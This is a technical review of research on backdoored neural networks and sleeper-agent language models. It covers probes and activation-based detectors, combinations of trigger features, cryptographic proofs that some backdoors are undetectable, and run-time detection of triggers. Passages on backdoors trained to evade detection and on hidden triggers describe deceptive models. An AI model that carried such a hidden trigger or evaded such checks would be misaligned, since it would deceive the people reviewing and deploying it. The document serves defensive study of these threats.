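A reviewer may not need to recognise the trigger if many triggers lead to the same internal state. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) took this approach soon after the original sleeper agents appeared. Its probes were simple classifiers that used a model's activations to predict whether it was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their reported AUROC as above 99 per cent. Given one prompt that activated the backdoor and one that didn't, a probe would score the first higher more than 99 times in 100. Probes trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts, with no information about the trigger, also reached this level.

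Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a reviewer doesn't have. The objection is fair when probes are used to find an unknown trigger. But a probe trained on generic pairs can still check each new input as it arrives, so a trigger could be caught in use without having been found first. The 2024 result also comes from models whose makers had not tried to hide the backdoor from probes. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the result may not hold for a backdoor that was hidden this way, or for another family of models.

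Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, give another reason to look for a state instead of a trigger. They trained image classifiers with four kinds of backdoor, then compared the average activations of images with and without the trigger. For one classifier, they moved the activations of clean images in the direction from the clean average to the triggered average, without changing the images. Moving them 60 per cent of the distance that the trigger would have moved them raised the average probability of the attacker's chosen class from about 7 per cent to 90 per cent, and moving them the full distance raised it to almost 100 per cent.

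They also searched for new image changes that would push the activations the same way. On a dataset with ten classes, these alternative triggers produced the attacker's target class in 92 to 100 per cent of cases. Two repair methods then reduced the original trigger's success to between 7 and 21 per cent, which is close to chance. New alternative triggers still worked on the repaired models 63 to 87 per cent of the time.

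A defender who removes one trigger may therefore not have removed the backdoor. But the experiments with new images are weaker evidence for a shared backdoor region than they appear from these numbers. A calculated perturbation can make many classifiers that have no backdoor output a chosen class. The search also favoured images that moved the activations along the backdoor direction, so we would expect the successful images to do so. The experiment that moved the activations directly is more convincing, because it shows that movement along this direction can itself change the model's answer.

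Looking for a class that attracts an unusual number of errors doesn't work either. When Abad and colleagues perturbed images to cause any error, the attacker's class was among the least common results. In one classifier, it accounted for about 1 per cent of the errors, while a search aimed at that class succeeded every time. A targeted search could easily reach the harmful region, but most images were not near it.

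*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also made backdoored language models answer harmful requests, and that the position of the trigger in the prompt made little difference. The trigger moved the models' activations for a harmful request towards those for harmless ones, so a reviewer looking for activations that stand out as harmful could miss them.

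The same difficulty would arise with the coding assistant. If all routes to the security hole pass through one feature for insecure code, a reviewer could find that feature without thinking of Portuguese hospitals. But any assistant that can explain security holes probably needs such a feature, just as the French-speaking models need features for French, so the reviewer would still have to find out what can activate it.

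### Signals from part of a combination

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, look for unusual combinations of activations. Their method, Beatrix, calculates a Gram matrix, whose entries come from multiplying pairs of activations:

$$G_{ij} = a_i a_j$$

Each product is large only if neither of its activations is small. Suppose two neurons often reach 0.9 on pictures of stop signs, but never on the same picture. An image on which both reach 0.9 would pass separate checks of the two neurons, but their product of 0.81 would stand out. Beatrix learns the usual range of such products for each class from clean images, including products of higher powers of the activations, and flags inputs that fall too far outside it.

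The main tests used backdoors with a different trigger pattern for every image. A pattern made for one image doesn't work on another, so the backdoor needs both the pattern and its matching image. This is a kind of conjunction, though not one of natural features. Beatrix detected whether a single image carried a trigger with F1 scores of 99.8 per cent on traffic signs and 97.2 per cent on a set of small photographs. STRIP, an older method that blends the image with others, scored below 30 per cent on both because blending breaks the match. Beatrix scored 91 per cent at identifying which classes of traffic sign a backdoor targeted, and the next best method capable of this scored 37 per cent.

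Beatrix was less accurate on text. When the trigger was a generated sentence, Beatrix caught 75 per cent of triggered comments and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean ones. If only one comment in a million contained the trigger, Beatrix would raise about 50,000 false alarms for each triggered comment.

A trigger made of natural features would be harder for Beatrix to detect, for two reasons. First, unusual combinations are often innocent. For example, the first Portuguese hospital to use an assistant with no hidden trigger would produce one. Second, Beatrix compares activations only in pairs. If Portuguese with dates, Portuguese with hospitals, and dates with hospitals are all common, every pair may look normal even when the combination of all three is new, unless some neuron responds to that combination.

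*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* comes closest to testing conjunctive triggers. The reviewer takes a trusted public model, trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, and then compares the two models on other prompts. Since the ordinary prompts contain no examples of the backdoor, the copy doesn't learn it, and the two models should differ most on prompts that trigger the backdoor.

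The researchers compared the models on 518 groups of ten prompts. Another language model wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They measured the mismatch in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A score of 1.6 was enough to put a group in the top 5 per cent.

The Harry Potter backdoor activates only when a prompt is about Harry Potter and has an obsessive tone. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession scored 6.1, and obsessive prompts about another fictional world scored 2.7. By a second measure, the Harry Potter group ranked first among all 518. Neither group activates the backdoor, but each half of the trigger left a clear trace in the activations. A reviewer who inspects a model's activations can therefore find partial signals of a trigger even when the model behaves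 like an exact AND.

The researchers had also trained the model on near misses, to teach it when not to quote Voldemort. Some of the mismatch on Harry Potter prompts may therefore reflect only this extra training on the subject. The mismatch would still direct a reviewer to the right area, but a trigger that arose by accident might not produce it.

Another of their backdoors has a conjunctive trigger of order 2 made entirely of natural features. The model favours redistribution of wealth only when a prompt both claims a connection to the US federal government and asks for a position on policy. Full triggers scored 7.0 and near misses 3.7, the smallest gap among the eight backdoors in the study. For a fixed DEPLOYMENT string in another model, the corresponding scores were 14.9 and 6.1. The detector still ranked the relevant groups of prompts much better than chance.

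The researchers also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to escape detection. In six attempts, the backdoor then fired on only 13 to 48 per cent of the prompts that should have activated it, and the Harry Potter group fell to between 9th and 86th place. This is better for the defender than Khilar's result, in which an attacker could hide the trigger from the method without weakening the backdoor. But the result covers only one backdoor, and the researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

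### From fixed strings to natural combinations

The table shows how few of these experiments used a combination of natural features.

| Study | What activated the backdoor | Combination of natural features? |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Features from several classes together | Yes |
| *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* | Four triggers based on meaning and four based on fixed text | Yes, for two of the eight |
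| Wen and colleagues | A token together with a minimum length | Only the length is natural |
| Hubinger and colleagues, and the later probes | A fixed string or a stated year | No |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | A fixed string or a stated year | No |
| Khilar | Fixed phrases | No |
| Kumar | A stated year | No |
| Antoun and colleagues | Fixed three-word phrases | No |
| *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* | Fixed strings | No |
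| Abad and colleagues | Image patterns and distortions | No |
| Ma and colleagues (Beatrix) | Fixed patterns, or a different pattern for each input | Not in the results above |

Among methods that succeed on fixed strings, those that recover the string itself will probably work worst on natural combinations of features, which have no fixed wording. The scanner's success on 41 of 47 models is therefore good evidence that it can find fixed triggers, but very little evidence that it would work on the coding assistant.

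Feature dictionaries may carry over a little better, but fixed phrases are an easy test for them too. Earlier circuit studies of the French trigger, which Antoun and colleagues summarise, found that the model combines the phrase's tokens at its last position in the early layers. The trigger is then a single signal in a known place, which a dictionary can learn if its training text contains the phrase. The features of a natural combination may be spread over a long document, and the model may not bring them together at one position.

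Methods that detect the harmful state depend less on the form of the trigger. If the coding assistant enters the same state before every deliberate security hole, a probe for that state should work whether the trigger is a strange string or a Portuguese hospital. The studies above give some support to this, but the probes that detected the sleeper agents were tested only on models triggered by a string or a year.

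Activation matching could even work better on natural combinations than on some fixed strings, because a trigger based on meaning has related subjects, and a broad set of prompts may include some of them. A reviewer who doesn't have an arbitrary string can't get close to it by trying similar prompts.

However, this advantage would be smaller if the features were common. If Portuguese, calendar code and hospitals each appear independently in 1 prompt in 100, the 10,000 ordinary prompts contain about 100 examples of each feature, and the copy could learn to match the suspect on each feature separately. But the prompts contain only about one example of each pair and almost certainly none of the full trigger, so any mismatch would probably appear only when a prompt combined at least two of the features. To find it, a reviewer would have to include the right pair, out of hundreds of billions,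 in her test prompts.

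## Backdoors that are provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions

Experiments can show that particular detectors failed on particular models, but a better detector might succeed. Cryptographers look for guarantees that cover every practical detector, including those nobody has invented yet. They assume that some well-studied mathematical problem is too hard for any practical computer, and prove that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve that problem. The guarantee holds only if the assumption is true, and only for the kind of model the proof describes.

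### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a reviewer has a test that flags 30 per cent of backdoored models and 10 per cent of clean ones. The test's advantage is the difference, 0.2. In general, let $h$ be a model from honest training, let $\tilde h$ be one from the attacker's training, and let the test $A$ output 1 when it flags a model. The advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\big|$$

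Guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1.

Two sources of models are statistically indistinguishable if every test has a tiny advantage, however much computing it uses. The largest advantage that any test can have equals the total variation distance between the two sources. If they produce an object $x$ with probability densities $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, this distance is

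$$d_{\mathrm{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |p(x) - q(x)|\,dx$$

For example, the distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time is 0.01. Nobody can tell the two coins apart from a single toss with an advantage above 0.01.

Computational indistinguishability is a weaker requirement because it considers only tests that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, the size of the problem. The advantage of any such test must be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below $1/n^{c}$ for every fixed $c$. For example, a good cipher can stretch a 256-bit key into a file of a million bits that no known practical test can tell apart from a million random bits. A reviewer with unlimited time could almost always tell the two files apart by trying all $2^{256}$ keys.

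Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues applied these ideas to backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their definition, the attacker's training produces a secret key along with the model, and anyone with the key can change the model's answer by slightly changing an input. In one of their examples, a bank buys a loan classifier from a contractor, who then charges customers for telling them which digits of their application to adjust.

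A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no polynomial-time test that only queries the model can distinguish it from an honestly trained model with more than negligible advantage. It is white-box undetectable if the same is true of tests that receive the complete model, including every weight. Both definitions compare the backdoored model with the output of a particular honest training procedure, and researchers have since disagreed about the right comparison.

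Unlike the coding assistant's trigger, a cryptographic trigger practically never occurs by accident, so ordinary use won't reveal the backdoor.

### A trigger that only the key holder can produce

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple trigger that resembles the conjunctive triggers discussed so far. Divide the bits of an input into $n$ groups, and secretly decide for each group whether it must contain an odd or an even number of ones. The trigger is present when every group meets its condition:

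$$\text{trigger}(x) = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \big(\text{parity of group } i = v_i\big)$$

Here $v_i$ is the required parity for group $i$, and the large ∧ is the AND of all the conditions. Each condition holds for about half of all inputs, so none is suspicious alone. They all hold together with probability $2^{-n}$, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for 128 groups. Someone who knows the parities can still activate the trigger on any input by changing at most one bit in each group.

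Querying the model won't reveal this trigger, because nearly matching it has no effect on the output. But the parities are stored in the weights, and a reviewer who reads them there can activate the backdoor herself.

A digital signature removes that weakness. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check signatures. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. In the theorem, the backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. It outputs the attacker's chosen answer if the signature is valid and the original model's answer otherwise.

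The result applies to every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so finding a difference efficiently would require forging a signature. This remains true when the reviewer has all the weights, because the weights contain only the public key. The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that somebody who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one.

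Each bit of a signature looks ordinary on its own. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that any signature check can be written as many small checks, each on a few bits, joined by one "giant AND". A small check that reads three bits and can pass at all will pass on at least one in eight random inputs. The AND passes only when the bits satisfy every small check at once, and producing such bits requires the private key.

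A reviewer with the weights can count how many of the small checks an input passes, but this count doesn't lead her to the trigger. The checks share bits, so changing a bit to satisfy one check can break another. If she could always reach a valid signature by increasing the count, she could forge signatures, which is assumed to be infeasible.

However, the mechanism may be easy to see. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it in their main version, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) notes that anyone who inspects the weights can easily discover the checking logic. A reviewer could find the neuron that computes the final AND, increase its activation, and watch the model's answer change. Recovering the trigger would still be infeasible, but she would know that the backdoor exists, which is usually enough reason to reject the model.

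An attacker can make the mechanism look more natural, but this doesn't prove that it is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues describe signature checks that fit in a network of only four layers and resemble trained ones, but they could not prove that these are white-box undetectable. Eggen and colleagues describe a 2024 construction for transformer language models whose backdoor no efficient attacker can activate without the key, even with access to all the weights. This backdoor isn't fully white-box undetectable either.

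Further training won't necessarily remove the check. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a weight only if a slight change would affect the model's output on the training data. The check has no effect on inputs without a valid signature, so gradient descent leaves most versions of it unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that every network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent doesn't change at all.

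### Hiding the key in random weights

White-box undetectability requires a backdoor with no visible checking logic. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for networks with one hidden layer of weights that training never changes. An honest trainer draws these weights at random, while the attacker draws weights that look random but share a secret regularity.

Their main example uses random Fourier features, an established method that passes random weighted sums of the input through a cosine. For an input $x$, each feature has the value

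$$\phi(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x\rangle + b)\big)$$

where $\langle g, x\rangle$ is the sum of the inputs weighted by the random numbers in $g$, and $b$ is a random shift. Training then chooses how to combine the features into a yes-or-no answer. In the backdoored network, the weights of every feature satisfy $\langle g, s\rangle \approx k + \tfrac{1}{2}$ for some whole number $k$, where $s$ is the secret key. Adding $s$ to the input therefore shifts the angle by a whole number of turns plus half a turn:

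$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x + s\rangle + b)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x\rangle + b)\big)$$

The trigger changes the sign of every feature at once, so the weighted sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor uses the same features as ordinary classification. No neuron is reserved for the trigger, and nothing in the network computes an AND.

To detect the backdoor, a reviewer has to notice that the weights are slightly too regular. If she knew the secret direction $s$, she could calculate $\langle g, s\rangle$ for each feature's weight vector $g$ and see that the values cluster around half-integers. Along almost any other direction, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. Distinguishing backdoored weights from random ones without $s$ is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors.

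The evidence that continuous learning with errors is hard comes from lattices. A lattice is the regular grid of points made by adding whole-number multiples of fixed vectors. In hundreds of dimensions, finding a short vector from one grid point to another seems to be extremely hard, even for a quantum computer. Anyone who could efficiently solve continuous learning with errors could also find approximately short vectors in any lattice. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that at least one of two standard short-vector problems has no polynomial-time quantum algorithm. If so, their backdoor is white-box undetectable, even by a reviewer who also has the training data.

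The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so a client could verify that the contractor ran the right algorithm on the right data and still receive a backdoored model. A possible defence is for the client to supply the random numbers or for several parties to generate them together. The theorem doesn't cover the usual case, in which training then changes the first layer, and it is not known whether the backdoor would survive that. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the trigger is added can subtract one from the other to get the key.

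Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software, which shows that it doesn't need specialised tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models. This result adds little to the case for undetectability, because the backdoor must also evade tests that nobody has thought of. The team did not try to reproduce the lattice argument.

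A more serious criticism is that the Fourier-feature backdoor gives its owner no advantage over other attackers. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) define a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with what an efficient attacker can do without the key. A strength above one means the key helps. They report that the 2022 construction has a strength below one, because an attacker without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. The theorem still shows that tampering can be undetectable, but this backdoor adds little to the danger.

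The other white-box result from 2022 concerns networks with one layer of random ReLU neurons. An honest trainer draws the weights so that they vary equally in every direction. In the backdoored network, they vary slightly more along one secret direction that involves only a few input features. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input spreads the neurons' values more widely. ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so the sum of the neurons' outputs rises, which can change the network's answer.

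Detecting this extra variation is the sparse PCA problem. (Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which data vary most.) If the secret direction uses 100 of 10,000 inputs, there are about 10²⁴² possible sets of inputs. That count alone doesn't prove that the search is hard, for the same reason that counting feature combinations doesn't.

The better evidence that sparse PCA is hard is its link to the planted clique problem. In this problem, each pair among $n$ people are friends with probability one half, and the task is to decide whether somebody has also secretly chosen $k$ people and made them all friends with one another. Researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time method works when $k$ is below about $\sqrt{n}$, and a good enough method for sparse PCA would give such a method. The resulting guarantee is slightly weaker than for Fourier features because, as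 Eggen and colleagues point out, a reviewer's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

### Backdoors that unlimited computing cannot detect

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved that their backdoored models are statistically close to honest ones, so even a reviewer with unlimited computing power and all the weights can hardly tell them apart. The networks can also have many layers.

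The backdoor described by Bogdanov and colleagues lets the key holder make a large change to an input while hardly changing the output. Such inputs are called invariance-based adversarial examples. Most research on adversarial examples concerns the reverse, in which a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. Suppose a system recognises products by turning each photograph into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The key holder can alter many pixels of a photograph while keeping its list almost the same, so the system treats two different images as showing the same product.

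The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a frozen matrix of random Gaussian numbers that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ values, with $m$ much smaller than $n$.
- The remaining layers together are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can't stretch or shrink the distance between two points by more than a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image.

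The second constraint makes the later layers robust. The proof needs this constraint because it ensures that any two inputs with nearly equal outputs are already nearly equal after the first layer. The security of the whole network then depends only on the random matrix.

The key is a list of numbers $z$, each +1 or −1, that the first layer maps almost to zero. If $A$ is the first layer's matrix, then

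$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

so $x$ and $x + z$ have nearly the same output for every $x$. The strength of the backdoor is

$$\frac{\text{smallest output distance that an efficient attacker can find without } z}{\text{largest output distance between } x \text{ and } x + z}$$

Under standard lattice assumptions, every efficient training method for such networks has a backdoored version with the following properties. The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The strength, again leaving out small factors, is at least about

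$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\beta\sqrt{nm}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how much the later layers distort distances. With a million inputs compressed to 1,000 values, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.03 and the strength is about 10²⁹⁶ divided by $\beta$. Ten layers of leaky ReLU neurons at a common setting could make $\beta$ as large as 10²⁰, which hardly matters beside that number.

The proof relies on the fact that an honest random matrix of this shape already has many keys, which are lists of +1s and −1s that it maps almost to zero, though nobody can find them efficiently. Because the attacker chooses a key and the matrix together, matrices with many keys are more likely than they should be, in exact proportion to the number of keys. Bogdanov and colleagues show that this number is nearly the same for almost all random matrices, so the distortion is small.

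A reviewer with unlimited computing power could therefore find a key by trying every list, but this would not show that somebody had planted it. The undetectability does not depend on any cryptographic assumption. The lattice assumption is needed only for the claim that other people can't find keys of their own.

A simple test, which sums the squares of all the entries in the matrix, has a small advantage in detecting the backdoor. The sum averages $mn$ for an honest matrix and about $m$ less for a backdoored one. With a million inputs and 1,000 values, the average falls by about 1,000, but the sum normally varies by about 45,000 from one matrix to the next. The test's advantage is about 0.009, so it would correctly classify about 50.4 per cent of an even mixture of honest and backdoored models. That isn't negligible by the 2022 definition, so the new guarantee is weaker in this respect,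 though stronger in another. If a contractor backdoored 8,000 such models independently, the average sum across all of them would give clear evidence of tampering.

The experiments go beyond what the theorem covers. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on small pictures of clothing, with 784 inputs compressed to 256 values. At that size, the formula for strength gives less than one, so it guarantees nothing. In other tests, with 100 inputs compressed to between 10 and 30 values, the planted key gave an output more than 100 million times closer to zero than anything three search algorithms could find. But an honest matrix of that size is unlikely to contain a key nearly that strong, so an exhaustive search would expose the planted one. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that no efficient test could do so, but they have not proved it.

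The constraints exclude most models in use, including language models, whose first layer is trained. The second constraint rules out ordinary ReLUs, which turn every negative value into zero, and classifiers that reduce their input to ten classes. The backdoor also doesn't let its owner choose the model's behaviour, so it couldn't make the coding assistant write a security hole. A trainer could even use the backdoor to prove who made the model, by revealing a key.

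### Obfuscating the whole model

Another approach is to make every part of the model unreadable. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing at a comparable speed but its code is very hard to understand. The cryptographic version is called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

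In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues assume that an honest company trains a model by any method and then obfuscates it to protect its secrets or its training data. They show how to obfuscate a network by converting it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscating the circuit, and converting the result back into a network. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, every procedure that trains a model and then obfuscates it this way has a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They extend the idea to language models with steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

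Obfuscation alone isn't enough, because a backdoored model and a clean one don't always give the same output. Goldwasser and colleagues raised this objection in 2022. The standard cryptographic solution is to imagine a third model with a check that no input can pass. This model behaves exactly like the clean one, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The next step is to replace the impossible check with one that a secret key can pass. If no efficient test can distinguish the two kinds of check, which one-way functions make possible, nobody can detect the replacement.

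This is the most general of the white-box theorems, since it allows any training method and lets the attacker choose the model's answer. But it applies only to models that their makers have obfuscated, so it doesn't cover a buyer who insists on an ordinary trained network. Obfuscation alone would make it hard for a reviewer to find meaningful features. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the known constructions are also too inefficient to be practical.

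### Claims about modern image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 try to bring white-box undetectability to trained image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a small sparse signal to the weights of the final layers and cover it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the resulting model from a reference model is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

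The difficulty is choosing the reference model. The 2022 theorem could compare the backdoored weights with fresh random ones, because honest training draws them at random. Nobody has a formula for the weights that ordinary training produces, so Choudhary and colleagues take a clean classifier and add the same random noise without the signal. They prove that the model with noise and a signal is indistinguishable from the model with noise alone.

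Eggen and colleagues object that, with the noise added, the reference is no longer a model that training would naturally produce. Choudhary and colleagues had defended it on the grounds that the noise is too weak to change any answer if the original classifier is confident enough. The noisy model is then as clean as the original, so a sound detector must classify it as clean. Since no efficient detector can distinguish the noisy model from the backdoored one, the detector must classify the backdoored model as clean too.

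The defence works against a detector that must never reject a clean model, but reviewers don't usually need a detector to meet that standard. Suppose ordinary training leaves some regular pattern in the weights and the noise blurs it. A detector that rejects every model with a blurred pattern would catch the backdoored classifier. It would also reject the noisy reference, but this would matter little if honest developers never release such models. The theorem doesn't rule out such a detector. The theorem would become more relevant if developers began adding similar noise for ordinary reasons.

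The claim that the noise never changes an answer can also hold for typical images, but it is unlikely to hold for every possible image. If a picture of a cat gradually turns into a picture of a dog, the cat and dog scores must be equal at some point, and a little noise can change the answer there.

In experiments on a standard set of small photographs, the trigger succeeded between 93.5 and 99.6 per cent of the time, depending on the type of network. Three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, equivalent to guessing correctly 56 per cent of the time on an even mix of clean and backdoored models. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice a loss near the top of that range.

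Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their own backdoor for image classifiers is undetectable. They strengthen a direction that the network has already learned for separating two classes, which avoids an artificial reference. However, a reviewer can estimate this direction, whereas the 2022 proofs require a random, secret direction. The conjecture also assumes that the reviewer can't train clean models for comparison.

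Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, missed the backdoor in all 16 of their test settings, but in some of these the backdoor added little to what an attacker could already do. For one kind of network, their trigger made the backdoored version classify cars as trucks 95 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the clean version. In a setting that used images of blood cells, the figures were 96 and 19 per cent, so the backdoor clearly mattered there.

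### How the results compare

In the table, "all weights" means that the test receives the complete model.

| Result | Models | What the test may use | Assumption | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Queries, in polynomial time | One-way functions exist | The check may be plain in the weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One layer of random cosine features | All weights and training data, in polynomial time | Short-vector problems on lattices are hard | Strength below one |
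| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One layer of random ReLU neurons | All weights, in polynomial time | Sparse PCA is hard | Advantage is small but not negligible |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that its maker then obfuscates | All weights, in polynomial time | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Honest models must be obfuscated too |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | All weights, with unlimited computing | None for undetectability; lattice problems for strength | Only makes different inputs look alike |
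| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | All weights, in polynomial time | Sparse PCA is hard | The reference model contains added noise |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | All weights, in practical tests | Undetectability is itself a conjecture | No proof |

No result in the table proves that an ordinary trained language model can contain a white-box undetectable backdoor. The signature theorem applies to language models, but it only shows that a backdoor can be undetectable to someone limited to querying the model. The obfuscation theorem applies only to language models that their developers have obfuscated.

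None of the theorems rules out defences that work without detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging a model's answers over slightly altered versions of each input, which can neutralise triggers that depend on small changes.

### The state of the assumptions

The existence of one-way functions is the safest of these assumptions, because almost all of modern cryptography needs it. Breaking one candidate function doesn't refute the assumption, since an attacker can use another. The planted clique assumption is less safe in one respect, because a reviewer can search for the clique in far less than exponential time. A random graph with $n$ vertices contains no clique much larger than $2\log_2 n$, so the reviewer can look for a planted one by checking all sets of vertices slightly larger than that. This takes about $n^{2\log_2 n}$ steps, which is still more than any polynomial.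 Indistinguishability obfuscation has credible candidates, but it requires more assumptions than the others.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with $n$ yes-or-no variables, grows exponentially with $n$. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives an algorithm that takes less than exponential time, but not necessarily polynomial time. For example, a running time of $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ would refute the hypothesis, yet for 10,000 variables it is about 10³⁰ steps. None of the backdoor theorems assumes the hypothesis, so its refutation doesn't affect them. One-way functions would be impossible if P equalled NP, but whether P equals NP remains an open question.

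The lattice results are closer to the backdoor theorems. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly longer than polynomial time. Structured lattices have extra symmetry that makes cryptography more efficient. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm doesn't break the US post-quantum standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

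The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues depend on lattices with no special structure, so this algorithm doesn't refute their assumptions. Even a quasi-polynomial algorithm for all lattices wouldn't refute the main assumption, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. But attackers would then need much larger networks for the same protection. Such an algorithm would also undermine a stronger assumption behind one version of the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues, in which the first layer compresses the input to a single number. The statistical undetectability of their models would hold regardless of any discovery about lattices.

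In July, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. That expectation already looks out of date. On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell which mathematical problems have become easier, but it excludes the newer post-quantum standards. If an attacker had built a backdoor using an affected signature scheme, a reviewer who could forge its signatures could also activate the backdoor. The signature theorem would still hold for any scheme that remains secure.

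## Detecting or neutralising a trigger when it arrives

The white-box theorems concern a reviewer who has a model but no input that activates its backdoor. An attacker who wants to use the backdoor eventually has to send such an input, so a defender who checks each input before acting on the model's answer can examine that input as well as the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls a check of the model alone "static" and a check of one input at run time "dynamic".

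### Why one input is easier to judge

A million features can form 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples, but an input with 100 active features contains only 161,700 of them. If that input activates a trigger of order 3, a defender who can recognise the harm can find the trigger by removing features one at a time.

With the signature backdoor, nobody can work out a valid signature from the weights. But when an input with a valid signature arrives, the neuron that computes the final AND becomes active for the first time. A monitor that records which neurons are active could detect this, even if its designer knew nothing about digital signatures.

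Certifying a model means ruling out every possible trigger, which is hard even for simple triggers. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether any fixed patch on an image can force a ReLU network to give a chosen answer, whatever the rest of the image shows. This problem is complete for the complexity class $\Sigma_2^P$, so it is as hard as any problem of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" Even checking one proposed patch means considering every possible image, whereas running the network on one image is quick. This is a worst-case result, so a typical network may be easier to certify.

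Run-time detection requires the defender to judge every input, so even a low false-alarm rate, such as Beatrix's, eventually produces many false alarms.

### The game between attacker and defender

Christiano and colleagues turn run-time detection into a game about a class of functions, such as all decision trees of a certain size. Each function answers 0 or 1 to every input. The game has four moves:

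1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but it may disagree with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. She sees the function's full description and can draw random inputs labelled with its answers. She then accepts or rejects the input.

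The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if a single method lets the defender win with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. She never sees the clean function when she has the backdoored one, so she can't compare their answers.

The attacker in this game can use a conjunctive trigger. After $x^*$ is drawn at random, the attacker can choose 20 of its bits and change the answer on every input that matches $x^*$ on all 20. If the inputs are random bit strings, this affects about one in a million of them, so $\varepsilon$ is about $10^{-6}$.

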